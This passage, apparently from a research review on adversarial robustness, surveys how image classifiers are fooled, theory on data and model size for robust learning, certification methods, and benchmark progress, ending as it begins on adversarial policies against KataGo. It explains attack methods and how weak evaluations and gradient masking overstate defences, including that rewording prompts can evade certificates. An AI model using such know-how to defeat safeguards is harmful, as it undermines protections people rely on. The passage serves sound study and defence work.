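The networks became easier to fool as resolution rose, so the theorem's failure does not mean that high-resolution images are safe. For the most robust network at each resolution, the researchers measured the mean squared change per colour value needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. Between 64 and 400 pixels, this fell about 6-fold for food, 15-fold for seeds and more than 20-fold for the synthetic images. For seeds, the typical change per value fell from 6.6 steps out of 255 to 1.7. But the number of values grew 39-fold, so the total distance to the nearest error still rose somewhat. If that distance had stayed constant, as in Shafahi's formula for a class of fixed density, the squared change per value would have fallen 39-fold.

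The paper leaves open whether the cause is geometry, the data or the networks. A simple construction points to the networks. A classifier for 256 by 256 images could average each block of 4 by 4 pixels and pass the result to the network trained on 64 by 64 images. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so this classifier would be roughly as hard to fool as the smaller network, with some loss of accuracy. Yet on the seed images, fooling the most robust network for 256 by 256 images took only a ninth of the squared change needed to fool the smaller one. The images don't force this loss of robustness, so it must come from how the networks learn to use the extra pixels.

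The attacks also worked when the researchers chose the wrong label in advance. On average, this took only two to four times the squared change needed when any wrong label would do. A picture of one kind of seed therefore lies near regions that the network assigns to each of the other kinds.

### How much of image space a network calls "cat"

Salvatore and colleagues offer an explanation for this in terms of what they call a perceptual manifold, the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class. For a class c and a confidence threshold of 0.9, it is

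$$\{x\in[0,1]^D : p(c\mid x)>0.9\},$$

where D is the number of values in an image and p(c | x) is the probability the network gives to class c. Their hypothesis is that this set extends in so many directions that it passes close to every picture, including pictures of other things.

To sample the set, they start from an image of random static and repeatedly change it in the direction that most increases the network's confidence in "cat", keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. They stop once the confidence passes 0.9. They repeat this from up to a million starting images and estimate the dimension of the resulting cloud of samples in two ways.

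The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples vary in different directions. If λ_j is their variance along the j-th of D perpendicular directions, it is

$$d_{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

Samples that vary equally in 50 directions and not at all in the others have a ratio of 50. Samples with variances of 8, 1 and 1 in three directions have a ratio of only 1.5, because most of the variance is in one direction.

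The other estimate uses each sample's two nearest neighbours, which tend to be almost equally far away when there are many dimensions. In d dimensions, the chance that the second is more than 10% further away than the first is 1.1 to the power −d, which is 83% in two dimensions, 15% in 20 and practically zero in 500. The researchers find the d that best fits the observed distances. With too few samples the method underestimates d, so its figures for networks are lower bounds.

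| Network | Values per image | Participation ratio: network / photographs | Two nearest neighbours: network / photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard classifier, small photographs | 3,072 | about 3,060 / 10 | at least 500 / 20 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat", small images | 3,072 | 2,650 / 10 | at least 412 / 21 |
| Standard classifier, large photographs | 150,528 | over 130,000 / 20 | not measured |
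| CLIP, large images | 150,528 | over 135,000 / 20 | at least 3,450 / 45 |

To connect dimension with distance, Salvatore and colleagues replace the set with a d-dimensional ellipsoid centred at a random point of the cube. For a random image, the expected squared distance to it is roughly

$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}}-R\Big\}^2,$$

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6. In the D − d directions where the ellipsoid is flat, it cannot come any closer to the image, so the whole difference remains. In the other d directions the ellipsoid extends towards the image by about R. With 3,072 values and a 20-dimensional ellipsoid, the first term is 509, almost the same as the 512 between two random images. With 3,060 dimensions it is 2. In the researchers' simulations, the total fell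 from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones.

That is a large drop, but it doesn't produce adversarial examples of the usual size. An attacker who changes all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 moves the input a squared distance of only 3. Whether an ellipsoid comes within that range depends on its size as well as its dimension.

### What the dimension estimates can show

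Strictly speaking, if a network accepts any image at all, the set of images it accepts has the full 3,072 dimensions, because a sufficiently small change in any direction to an image with 95% confidence will leave it above 90%. The two estimates therefore describe how the samples are scattered. They don't measure volume, and neither would change if all the samples moved a thousand times closer to their average. The argument that more dimensions mean exponentially more images works only if the set is also reasonably wide in each direction.

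The comparison with people also uses different standards for each side. Salvatore and colleagues count every image the network accepts as a cat, but for people they count only photographs of cats. People can recognise a cat in a drawing or under faint static, and static can vary in 3,072 independent ways. Human categories may also lie closer together than we assume. According to the 2024 forum essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Guy Gaziv and colleagues used robust networks to design changes of size 30 to photographs that are typically about 130 apart. These changes altered what people said they saw when shown the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds, while random changes of the same size had no effect. The gap between 3,060 and 10 therefore overstates how much people and networks differ. The difference is still large, since the standard network's samples look like static to a person.

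As a control, the CLIP experiment included a string of gibberish that no picture could match, alongside sensible descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom". The images accepted for the gibberish formed a set of the same dimension as the others and looked just like them. The high dimension therefore comes from the network or the way of sampling it, not from bedrooms being a varied category. Images had to reach a similarity score of 0.6 to be accepted. Real photographs score only about 0.3 against simple descriptions, so most ordinary photographs of bedrooms would fall outside CLIP's "bedroom" set. The experiment shows that CLIP gives very high scores to an enormous variety of static, but it is weaker evidence of how CLIP treats pictures that resemble photographs.

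### Does lower dimension make a network robust?

If the hypothesis is right, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional sets. Salvatore and colleagues tested 18 classifiers of small photographs, whose robust accuracy ranged from zero to over 70%, and found a clear negative correlation between robust accuracy and dimension. The participation ratio fell from about 3,060 to about 250 in the most robust networks, although they weren't trained to reduce it. Samples from a network with 43% robust accuracy looked like static. In samples from a network with 71%, a person could recognise the horse, dog and deer, whose sets had participation ratios between 80 and 140. The trend also held for large photographs.

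They also predicted, correctly, that a lower-dimensional set would be further from a random image. The average squared distance from static to the nearest accepted image they found was near zero for the highest dimensions and about 600 for the lowest. Starting from photographs gave similar but slightly shorter distances. This support is weaker than it looks, because the dimension estimate and the distance come from the same search. If a network accepts static after a tiny change, the samples are still almost pure static and vary in nearly every direction. Larger changes give the samples more shared structure, which lowers the dimension estimate.

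The fixed 90% threshold is another complication because robust networks are generally less confident. Their confidence is 60% to 70% on photographs they classify correctly, compared with 95% or more for standard networks. Reaching 90% therefore means going well above a robust network's usual confidence, and may take larger changes for that reason alone. Repeating the test with a threshold matched to each network's usual confidence would show how much of the correlation remains.

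Even a solid correlation wouldn't establish that lower dimension causes robustness. The robust networks in the sample come mainly from adversarial training, which could reduce the dimension as a side effect. Low dimension also isn't strictly necessary for robustness. Suppose we add a rule to a robust classifier that labels any image of obvious static a cat. Static differs from photographs by far more than 8/255, so robust accuracy on photographs would hardly change, but the "cat" set would now extend in almost every direction. To test whether low dimension causes robustness, researchers could train networks to have low-dimensional sets without showing them any adversarial examples, and then attack them. Salvatore and colleagues suggest reducing the dimension through new training methods but did not try it.

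Their measurements bear on LeCun's premise that nothing controls a model's behaviour far from its training data. The premise looks about right for standard image classifiers, since a slight change to almost any image of static makes them confidently classify it as a cat. Adversarial training alters images only within a small distance of the training pictures, yet robust networks accept a much narrower range of images than standard ones do, even when the search starts from static. Some of that difference may reflect their lower confidence. Lower confidence doesn't explain the recognisable horses and dogs as easily, and these suggest that the training also changed what the networks respond to in parts of the input space it never reached.

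## How much data, model size or proof would full robustness need?

Even if a robust classifier exists for natural images, developers have to find it from a limited number of examples and store it in a network of limited size. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) calculated how many examples are needed to find one in a problem simple enough to solve mathematically.

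### Two overlapping clouds of points

Each example is a list of d numbers and belongs to one of two classes. In the simplest version, each number averages either +1 or −1 in one class and the opposite in the other, and the learner isn't given these averages. Each number also has normally distributed noise, with a standard deviation σ several times larger than 1.

A learner can do well after seeing a single example. To classify a new one, it multiplies the two examples' lists number by number and adds up the products. If both examples belong to the same class, the pattern adds 1 to each of the 3,072 products, or 3,072 in total. The noise terms have random signs and mostly cancel. With σ at 4.8, they typically add or subtract about 1,300 in total, so the sum has the right sign 99% of the time.

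If an attacker can shift every number in the new example by up to ε, the best attack shifts each one against the sign of its counterpart in the stored example, so that every shift lowers the sum. The stored numbers have an average size of about 3.9, most of it noise. With ε at 0.25, an eighth of the distance between the class averages, the attack removes about 3,000 from the sum, which is almost all of it.

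Averaging n examples before storing them divides the noise by √n and leaves the attacker less to exploit. The attack removes roughly εσd/√n from a sum of d, so n has to be larger than about ε²σ². One example is enough for ordinary accuracy as long as σ² grows no faster than √d. At that noise level, robust accuracy needs a number of examples on the order of

$$n \approx \varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}.$$

The square root of the dimension is 55 for small colour images and 388 for large ones, so by this formula the requirement grows about sevenfold from one to the other. Direct calculation gives growth of about threefold, because the formula isn't accurate until the dimension is much higher:

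| | 3,072 numbers | 150,528 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in each number (σ) | 4.8 | 12.9 |
| Examples needed for 99% ordinary accuracy | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy of the one-example classifier under attack (ε = 0.25) | about 50% | almost zero |
| Examples needed for 99% accuracy under attack, by averaging | about 5 | about 14 |

These figures are upper bounds on the data required, since a better method than averaging might need fewer examples. Schmidt and colleagues also proved a lower bound that holds for every method. An attacker can use the training examples to make a best guess at the pattern. If no number in that guess is larger than ε, the attacker can subtract the whole guess from one class and add it to the other. The two classes then look identical to anyone with the same training data, so no classifier can do better than chance. This works as long as n is below roughly ε²√d/log d, which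 nearly matches the upper bound.

With ε at 0.25, the lower bound rules out learning from a single example only when the data has about a million dimensions or more, so it sets no limit at the sizes in the table. It establishes how the amount of data needed grows with dimension, but not that image classifiers of today's sizes need many times more data.

The experiments are better evidence about images. Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on subsets of three image collections, and the networks always needed more images to reach a given accuracy under attack than without one. On a collection of over 600,000 images of house numbers, ordinary accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. On small images of objects, an adversarially trained network resisted attacks on nearly all its training images but on only 47% of new ones. Since the network was large enough to fit its training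 images under attack, a lack of data is a plausible cause of this gap. Synthetic training images have since raised robust accuracy.

The number of examples needed also depends on the kind of data. If every input value is exactly +1 or −1, as in a black-and-white image, a classifier can first round each value to the nearer of the two. Rounding undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is again enough. A rounding layer greatly reduced the number of images needed for handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference for colour photographs.

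### When robustness needs no extra examples

Two theoretical results from 2026 seem to contradict this. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor, when the learner has to be ready for any distribution of data. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, had reached the same result slightly earlier for problems in which some available rule makes no errors under attack. In those problems the number of examples is on the order of

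$$\frac{\text{VC dimension}}{\text{error rate}}.$$

The VC dimension measures the flexibility of a set of rules as the largest number of points the rules can label in every possible way. For flat boundaries through the origin of a 3,072-dimensional space, it is 3,072, so reaching a 1% error rate takes on the order of 300,000 examples, with or without an attacker.

There is no contradiction, because this is the amount of data needed for the worst possible distribution, where ordinary learning also needs a lot. The two clouds are a favourable distribution, where ordinary learning needs very little data and robust learning needs more, but still far less than in the worst case.

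The bound on the data needed doesn't depend on how many changes to an input are allowed. It would stay the same even if they included every rewording of a prompt, so the vast number of possible inputs doesn't by itself make robust learning need more data. But the learner must be given the exact set of allowed changes, and training must find the rule that makes the fewest errors under the worst of them. Gradient search only approximates this for images, and nobody can list all the rewordings of a prompt.

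Ordinary adversarial training can also fail where these methods succeed. Montasser and colleagues showed in 2019 that, even for some sets of rules with a VC dimension of 1, no method that outputs a single rule from the set learns to resist attack, however many examples it gets. The new methods train many models on random subsets of the data and take a majority vote. Each model may have an error close to almost every input, but the errors are in different places. To defeat the vote, an attacker has to find one altered input that fools at least half the models.

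This requires more computation. For flat cuts, the number of models needed is on the order of the dimension. For some other sets of rules, the number doubles with each unit of VC dimension and reaches about two million at a VC dimension of 20. Montasser proved that in such cases any method that relies on this kind of training can fail if it uses fewer models, no matter how much data it has.

### A guarantee that takes 10⁶¹⁴⁴ examples

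The numbers are far larger when the theory assumes nothing about the classifier's shape. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) compares the boundary that adversarial training draws between two classes with the best possible boundary. With unlimited data, the two are at most a constant times ε apart if the best boundary is smooth, or a constant times √ε if it has corners. The dimension affects the constant but not the power of ε.

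With limited data, they proved that the same guarantees hold once the number of examples reaches about

$$\varepsilon^{-Cd},$$

where C lies between 1.5 and 3. For a smooth boundary C is about 2, so with ε at a tenth of the width of the space and 3,072 dimensions, this comes to 10⁶¹⁴⁴ examples.

This is an upper bound, so that many examples are enough, but fewer might be too. Some exponential growth is likely in this setting, because a boundary of any shape could have a bump anywhere, and the learner needs examples near each possible bump to find it. The theorem also assumes that both classes are spread over the whole region, whereas photographs occupy a tiny part of image space. The result is a good reason not to rely on data alone to get the boundary right everywhere, but it doesn't predict how many photographs a network needs.

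### When more data makes a model easier to attack

More data can even do harm if a model fits every training example exactly. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, studied models that predict a number from measurements with random errors. A model that reproduces every training value also reproduces the errors, as narrow spikes at the training points. Ordinary test inputs rarely land on a spike, so average accuracy can remain excellent, but an attacker can move an input onto the worst spike within reach.

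Suppose a million training points are spread evenly over a square with sides of length 1, and the attacker may shift each coordinate by up to 0.05. About 10,000 points are then within reach, and the largest error among them is typically about four standard deviations. With 100 times as much data, it is about five. Higher dimension helps here because it spreads the points out. With six coordinates instead of two, only about one of the million points is within reach, and with ten there is usually none.

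In a simulation with 80 training points and one input variable ranging from −2 to 2, an attack of size 0.05 on the input raised the error of a smooth estimate from 0.072 to 0.158, and that of a method that fits the points exactly from 0.093 to 0.827. If the model is allowed to miss its training values by a modest margin, its error again falls at the best possible rate as data is added.

Peng and Yang conclude that networks which fit their training data almost perfectly cannot be optimally robust, whatever their architecture. Their theorem hardly supports this for images, because the extra damage in their formula depends on how many training points the attacker can reach, and that number is practically zero for perturbations of 8/255 in 3,072 dimensions. Image classifiers are still easy to fool, so their weakness must have another cause.

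### The law of robustness

A model also needs enough parameters to fit its data without changing abruptly between nearby inputs. The Lipschitz constant L of a function is its greatest steepness, the most its output can change per unit of distance. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a model with p parameters that fits n noisy examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise warrants must have a steepness of at least roughly

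$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

Keeping L near 1 therefore takes about n times d parameters, although n parameters are usually enough to fit the data at all.

The proof starts with a single function chosen before anyone sees the data. If the function isn't steep, concentration of measure means it takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs, so its chance of matching n random labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²), where d is the input dimension and L is the limit on the function's steepness. A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors. It is very unlikely that any of them fits the labels unless p is at least about nd/L².

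For 50,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, a smooth fit takes roughly 154 million parameters, which is the number of images (n) times the number of values in each image (d). A network with one million parameters could still fit the labels, but somewhere it would have to be about 12 times as steep as the smooth fit.

The right value of d for real images is uncertain. Bubeck and Sellke suggest an effective dimension far below the number of pixel values, but call the resulting estimates highly speculative. For handwritten digits, they predict that a robust network would need 1 to 10 million parameters. In the 2017 experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. For a standard collection of 14 million large photographs, Bubeck and Sellke predict 10 to 100 billion parameters, about a hundred times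 the size of the robust networks of the time.

The law's three main assumptions are that the inputs show concentration of measure, the weights are not astronomically large, and the labels contain noise that the model fits. Later work has loosened the first two. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) covers data with more extreme values, under an additional condition. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) removes the limit on weights for small networks of a common type, though three-layer networks with unlimited weights can break the law. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) derives a version for classifiers, which also requires on the order of n times d parameters.

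The guarantee is much weaker without concentration of measure. For arbitrary data, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) gives a minimum steepness on the order of n^(1/d). For the 50,000 small images, n^(1/d) is 1.004, which is no real constraint.

The noise assumption limits the law most. A robust rule for the two clouds needs only 3,072 parameters, one for each input number, because it ignores the noise in individual examples instead of memorising it. Bubeck and Sellke note that a developer could avoid the law's conclusion by stopping training once the error falls to the noise level, and that early stopping had already helped in experiments.

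Having enough parameters doesn't guarantee robustness on new inputs either. Bubeck and Sellke show that about nd parameters are enough to fit the training data smoothly, using a model that stores every training point with its label and places a smooth bump around each. On a high-dimensional sphere, almost every new point lies outside all the bumps, where the model outputs zero. This model is the lookup table that LeCun describes, smooth and perfect on its training data but useless elsewhere. Bubeck and Sellke call the connection between their result and robust accuracy on new data an open problem. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) begins to address it, but its general bound again has the weak n-to-the-1/d form.

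### Settling for most perturbations

A classifier needs far less data if it only has to withstand most perturbations of each input, say 99% of those within the allowed distance. In the two-cloud problem, random shifts of up to 0.25 have random signs, so their effects cancel, as the noise does. The classifier that learned from one example of 3,072 numbers withstands at least 99% of these shifts on about 98.8% of inputs. Its accuracy is 99% on unshifted inputs and no better than chance under the worst shift.

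Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, proved that this can hold more generally. In some learning problems, robustness to most perturbations takes no more examples than ordinary accuracy, while robustness to all of them is impossible to learn. (The later results on voting imply that a majority vote could succeed in such problems, where no single rule does.)

Whether the weaker goal is enough depends on the source of the perturbations. Camera noise doesn't depend on the classifier, so a 1% failure rate under random noise means about one error in 100 noisy pictures. But an attacker with access to the gradient can use it to find the 1% of perturbations that cause errors.

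### Certifying one input at a time

Randomized smoothing classifies a picture by taking a vote over noisy copies of it, which turns robustness to most random noise into a guarantee against every small perturbation. In the standard version, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter published in 2019, the software adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation s to every colour value.

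Suppose a fraction p of the noisy copies come out as "cat". If an attacker shifts the picture, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it, and some copies may cross into regions with other labels. The shift does the most damage when the "cat" region ends in a flat boundary at right angles to it. Even then, "cat" keeps its majority as long as the length of the shift is less than

$$R = s\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

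where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable stays below with probability p. With s at 0.25 and 97.7% of copies labelled "cat", that number is 2 and the certified radius R is 0.5. The proof needs no knowledge of the network's internal workings, so it applies to networks of any size.

The radius is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squares of all the changes. A change of t in each of d values has a length of t√d, so a radius of 0.5 allows a change to every value of

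$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{3{,}072}}\approx\frac{2.3}{255}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{150{,}528}}\approx\frac{0.33}{255}.$$

For large images, that is less than one colour step. Covering the usual limit of 8/255 requires a radius of 1.74 for small images and 12.2 for large ones.

A larger radius needs more noise or a more nearly unanimous vote, and the number of copies limits how high the agreement rate p can be shown to be. If all of 100,000 copies agree, p is above 99.993% with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 3.8 times s. To certify 8/255 with such a vote, the noise level s would have to be about 0.46 for small images and 3.2 for large ones, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

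Noise matters less at high resolution. Averaging blocks of 7 by 7 pixels shrinks a 224-pixel image to 32 pixels and divides the noise by 7, so the figure of 3.2 for large images falls to 0.46. A fixed radius guarantees less per pixel as the dimension grows, but an enlarged picture can tolerate proportionally more noise. The main difficulty already exists in the small image, where noise of 0.46 hides most of what the picture shows.

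Another way to prove robustness is to build a network with a known limit L on how fast each class's score can change as the input changes. If the winning score leads the next highest by m, no change to the input smaller than m/(2L) can alter the label. This method needs no noisy copies of the input, but the network has to separate the classes using scores that change slowly.

A service can compute a certificate for each picture it receives, even one nobody foresaw, and decline to answer when the certified radius is too small. If a picture has a certified radius of 0.5, an attacker who moved it by 0.5 or less can't have changed its label, because the original lies within that distance and gets the same label. The label may still be wrong, since a network can give the same wrong label to every picture in a neighbourhood.

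A certificate also covers only the kind of change it is defined for. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) points out that a robustness guarantee may need a threat model that natural changes in the data don't supply. Rotating a photograph with sharp edges by a few degrees moves it a distance much greater than 0.5. A comparable certificate for prompts could cover changes to a limited number of tokens, but an attacker who rewords a request may change nearly every token.

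## How far has adversarial training got with images and games?

Most research on adversarial training uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten categories, such as cats, ships and frogs. Researchers train on 50,000 of them and test on the other 10,000. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues trained a classifier that scored 45.8% on the test pictures when an attacker could change every colour value by up to 8/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the record under the same limit was 75.28% by July 2026.

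The record comes from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every classifier with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. AutoAttack usually finds more errors than the 20-step search used for the 2017 figure, so the real gain is probably a little more than 29 points. The best classifier is still wrong on about a quarter of the test photographs under attack, including the 6% it gets wrong without an attack.

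### What raised the score

Extra training images made the biggest difference. Schmidt and colleagues suspected in 2018 that a lack of data was limiting robust accuracy, and image generators later supplied millions more images. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained the same network on different mixtures of real and generated photographs. Its robust accuracy against a 40-step search rose from 56.9% with real photographs alone to 73.8% with nine generated images for every real one. Its accuracy on unaltered photographs rose from 77% to 94%.

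Larger networks and longer training added less. Wu and colleagues started from a network that scored 71.3% under AutoAttack. A larger network scored 0.9 points more, and training the original three times as long added 1.2 points. When they trained the larger network five times as long, it scored 74.97%.

Developers also must divide their computing budget between a bigger network and more images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found that earlier researchers had made their networks too big. The previous record holder had 267 million parameters and scored 70.7%. With the same amount of computation, a network with 79 million parameters trained on more images and scored 71.6%. Their best network trained on 500 million images and scored 73.71%, a record at the time.

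### A forecast ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues also tried to predict how far this approach could go. They trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million images and fitted a formula to the loss, which combined errors with and without an attack. For generated images as good as real ones, the formula is

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results. The first two terms shrink towards zero as the network and the dataset grow, but E stays. In terms of accuracy, E corresponds to a ceiling of about 90%. Getting close to it would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of 2024.

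This forecast goes far beyond its evidence. The largest run the researchers used to fit the law took about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations by their formula, and the forecast extrapolates to about four billion times that amount. The constants also describe only one family of networks and one training method, and a better method could have a lower E.

To find out where the ceiling came from, the researchers looked at the 2,629 test images on which their best network failed under attack. Three members of the team tried to classify the altered images and were right about 64% of the time on average, about 25 percentage points less often than on the unaltered versions. If they had classified all the other test images correctly, their overall accuracy would have been 90.5%, close to the forecast ceiling.

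The team judged that 727 of the altered images no longer clearly showed what their label said. In about 280 of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, for example because a horse now looked like another animal. The limit of 8/255 is meant to preserve a picture's content, but on such small pictures it doesn't always do so when the attack is designed against a robust network. Without the 727 images, the network's score rises from 73.7% to 79.5%.

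Three colleagues are a very small sample, and the match with the forecast may be partly luck. The attack was also designed to fool the network, and one designed to fool people might have fooled them more often. But the test shows that 100% is the wrong target for this benchmark and that the network was still about 17 points behind people.

The record has risen by only 1.6 points since then. The network from Wu and colleagues is a transformer, unlike the convolutional networks used for the forecast. It trained on about as many images as Bartoldson's best network, counting repeats, and scored 1.3 points higher. Bunzel found no model on RobustBench from after 2024. This slow progress is consistent with the forecast, but it is weak evidence about a ceiling that is still 15 points away, and a loss of interest in the benchmark could also explain it.

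### How a weak attack can inflate the score

The current record holder is Bartoldson's network as modified in *MeanSparse* by Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024). They noticed that small variations in a network's internal values hardly help it classify ordinary pictures but give an attacker something to exploit. Their method erases these variations by replacing any internal value close to its average with that average. It needs no retraining and raised the score from 73.71% to 75.28%.

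Erasing small changes also erases the gradient that most attacks follow, so part of this gain could come from a weaker search instead of a better classifier. Amini and colleagues acknowledged this problem and tested for it on a smaller network. The method raised that network's robust accuracy from 51.6% to 53.9% against a standard 50-step search, and an attack redesigned to get around the method lowered it only to 53.6%. An attack that doesn't use gradients also found fewer errors with the method than without it. Most of the gain on the smaller network therefore looks real, but the tests on the record holder did not include the redesigned attack.

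A more ambitious defence shows how badly misleading such scores can be. In *Ensemble Everything Everywhere* (2024), Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan reported a robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 without any adversarial training, and about 78% with some added, which would have been the record. Their classifier takes several copies of a picture at different resolutions, each with random noise and small shifts. It combines predictions from several layers of the network so that no single layer can decide the result. An attacker would have to find one change that works at every resolution and in most layers. The changes that attacks found often looked to people like the attacker's target class, which seemed to confirm that the classifier recognised pictures much as people do.

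Later in 2024, Jie Zhang, Nicholas Carlini, Florian Tramèr and colleagues re-evaluated the defence in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*. They found that its random noise and its way of combining predictions made the errors harder to find by following the gradient but did not remove them. Standard adaptations to the attack, such as averaging the gradient over many random draws, reduced robust accuracy to below 15% on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

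AutoAttack had been applied to a kind of defence it was not designed for. RobustBench restricts the models it considers for this reason, and its original rules exclude classifiers with random elements. It also accepts attacks that researchers design for a particular entry, and lists the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for that entry. But such attacks take time and skill to design, so a high score may only mean that nobody has designed one for that model yet. The scores of ordinary adversarially trained networks have held up better, partly because many researchers have attacked these networks for years.

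### ImageNet and the cost to ordinary accuracy

ImageNet is a much harder test, with large photographs in 1,000 categories, and RobustBench halves the limit to 4/255 for it. The best robust accuracy there is 62.12%, from a transformer with Amini's modification, which added 2.6 points. Only one of the 30 ImageNet models that Bunzel examined used additional training data, the technique that helped most on CIFAR-10. Average accuracy on unaltered photographs rose from 63% for the 2019 models to 77% for the 2024 models.

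Robust classifiers still make more mistakes on ordinary pictures than the best standard ones do:

| Test and limit | Best robust accuracy | Same model, no attack | Best standard model, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per value | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean distance of 0.5 | 87.3% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per value | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per value | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

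On CIFAR-10, the most robust model makes about 13 times as many errors on unaltered photographs as the best standard model. Some of that difference comes from the networks' designs. When Bunzel compared each robust model with a standard model of the same or similar design, the average gap was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

Whether robustness is worth the lost accuracy on ordinary pictures depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose all errors are equally bad and a standard classifier gets every attacked picture wrong, which is close to the truth at these limits. The robust model then makes fewer errors overall once attackers supply more than about 7% of the pictures on CIFAR-10, or about 16% on ImageNet. Few services face attacks that often, though one successful attack on a security system may do more harm than many ordinary mistakes.

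### Attacks left out of training

All these scores are for the kind of attack the networks trained on. Awasthi, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Across Representation Spaces*, also tested networks on attacks left out of training. They described each picture both as the usual list of pixel values and by its discrete cosine transform, which represents the picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad gradations of light to fine stripes. A small change to the strength of each wave can be as hard to see as a small change to each pixel, but it may change some pixels by much more than the usual limit.

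Amini and colleagues also took a small network trained at 8/255 and tested it on larger changes and on changes measured by Euclidean distance. The first two rows of the table describe that network, and the last two come from Awasthi and colleagues.

| Attack used in training | Robust accuracy on it | Attack left out | Robust accuracy on that | Accuracy with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel changes up to 8/255 | 49.1% | Pixel changes up to 16/255 | 12.0% | 84.6% |
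| Pixel changes up to 8/255 | 49.1% | Euclidean distance of 0.5 | 60.0% | 84.6% |
| Small pixel changes | 44.0% | Small wave changes | 27.3% | 80.2% |
| Small wave changes | 51.9% | Small pixel changes | 11.8% | 74.9% |

Training carried over to some extent in every case. An ordinary network of the same design as Amini's scored zero at 4/255, so the 12% at 16/255 is a small but real benefit. Accuracy also fell gradually beyond the trained limit, with 28% at 12/255. The 11.8% in the last row is low, but an ordinary network would score close to zero there.

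The good result for Euclidean distance comes from an easy case. A change of length 0.5 spread evenly over a small picture moves each value by only 2.3 steps, well within the range the network trained on. Only changes concentrated on a few pixels fall outside that range. The wave changes overlap less with the pixel changes used in training, and robust accuracy drops much further on them.

One remedy is to train on several kinds of attack at once. Awasthi and colleagues combined six, three on pixels and three on waves. For each batch of pictures, their method picks one attack at random, favouring those that currently do the most damage, so training takes little more computation than it would with a single attack. This helps against all six attacks, but training still leaves out any others.

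Rotating or shifting an image is further from the usual threat model, which covers small changes to pixel values. Logan Engstrom and colleagues found in 2017 that small rotations and shifts are enough to fool many image classifiers, and that training on pixel changes gives little protection against them.

Adversarial training can make image classifiers worse at handling changes in weather and lighting. Dong Yin and colleagues reported in 2019 that adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers did better than ordinary ones on pictures with added noise or blur, but worse on pictures with simulated fog or reduced contrast. The training had taught the networks to rely less on fine detail and more on broad patterns of light and dark, which fog disturbs. Robey proposes learning from data how natural conditions change a picture, then training on the worst of those changes. This method requires developers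 to have examples of each condition in advance.

These results suggest that adversarial training gives partial coverage. Training against one attack improves a classifier's response to some others, so the classifier learns more than a list of memorised corrections. But the benefit shrinks as the new attack becomes less similar to the one used in training, and the training makes the classifier worse at handling some natural changes to its input.

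### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak play

Robustness should be easier to achieve in the board game Go than with images. The rules are fixed, a computer can tell who won, and developers can generate as many training games as their computing power allows. An attack can't make the right answer ambiguous, as it can with a photograph, and a program doesn't have to play worse in ordinary games to resist unusual ones. The space is still enormous, because each of the 361 points on the board can be empty, black or white, which gives about 10¹⁷² arrangements.

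KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and evaluates positions, and a search looks ahead from the current position. Search is measured in visits, and KataGo plays better than any human from about 64 visits per move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes training a second program, the adversary, only to beat KataGo. The adversary learned by repeatedly playing a fixed copy of KataGo. It could query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but couldn't see the network's weights or use its gradient.

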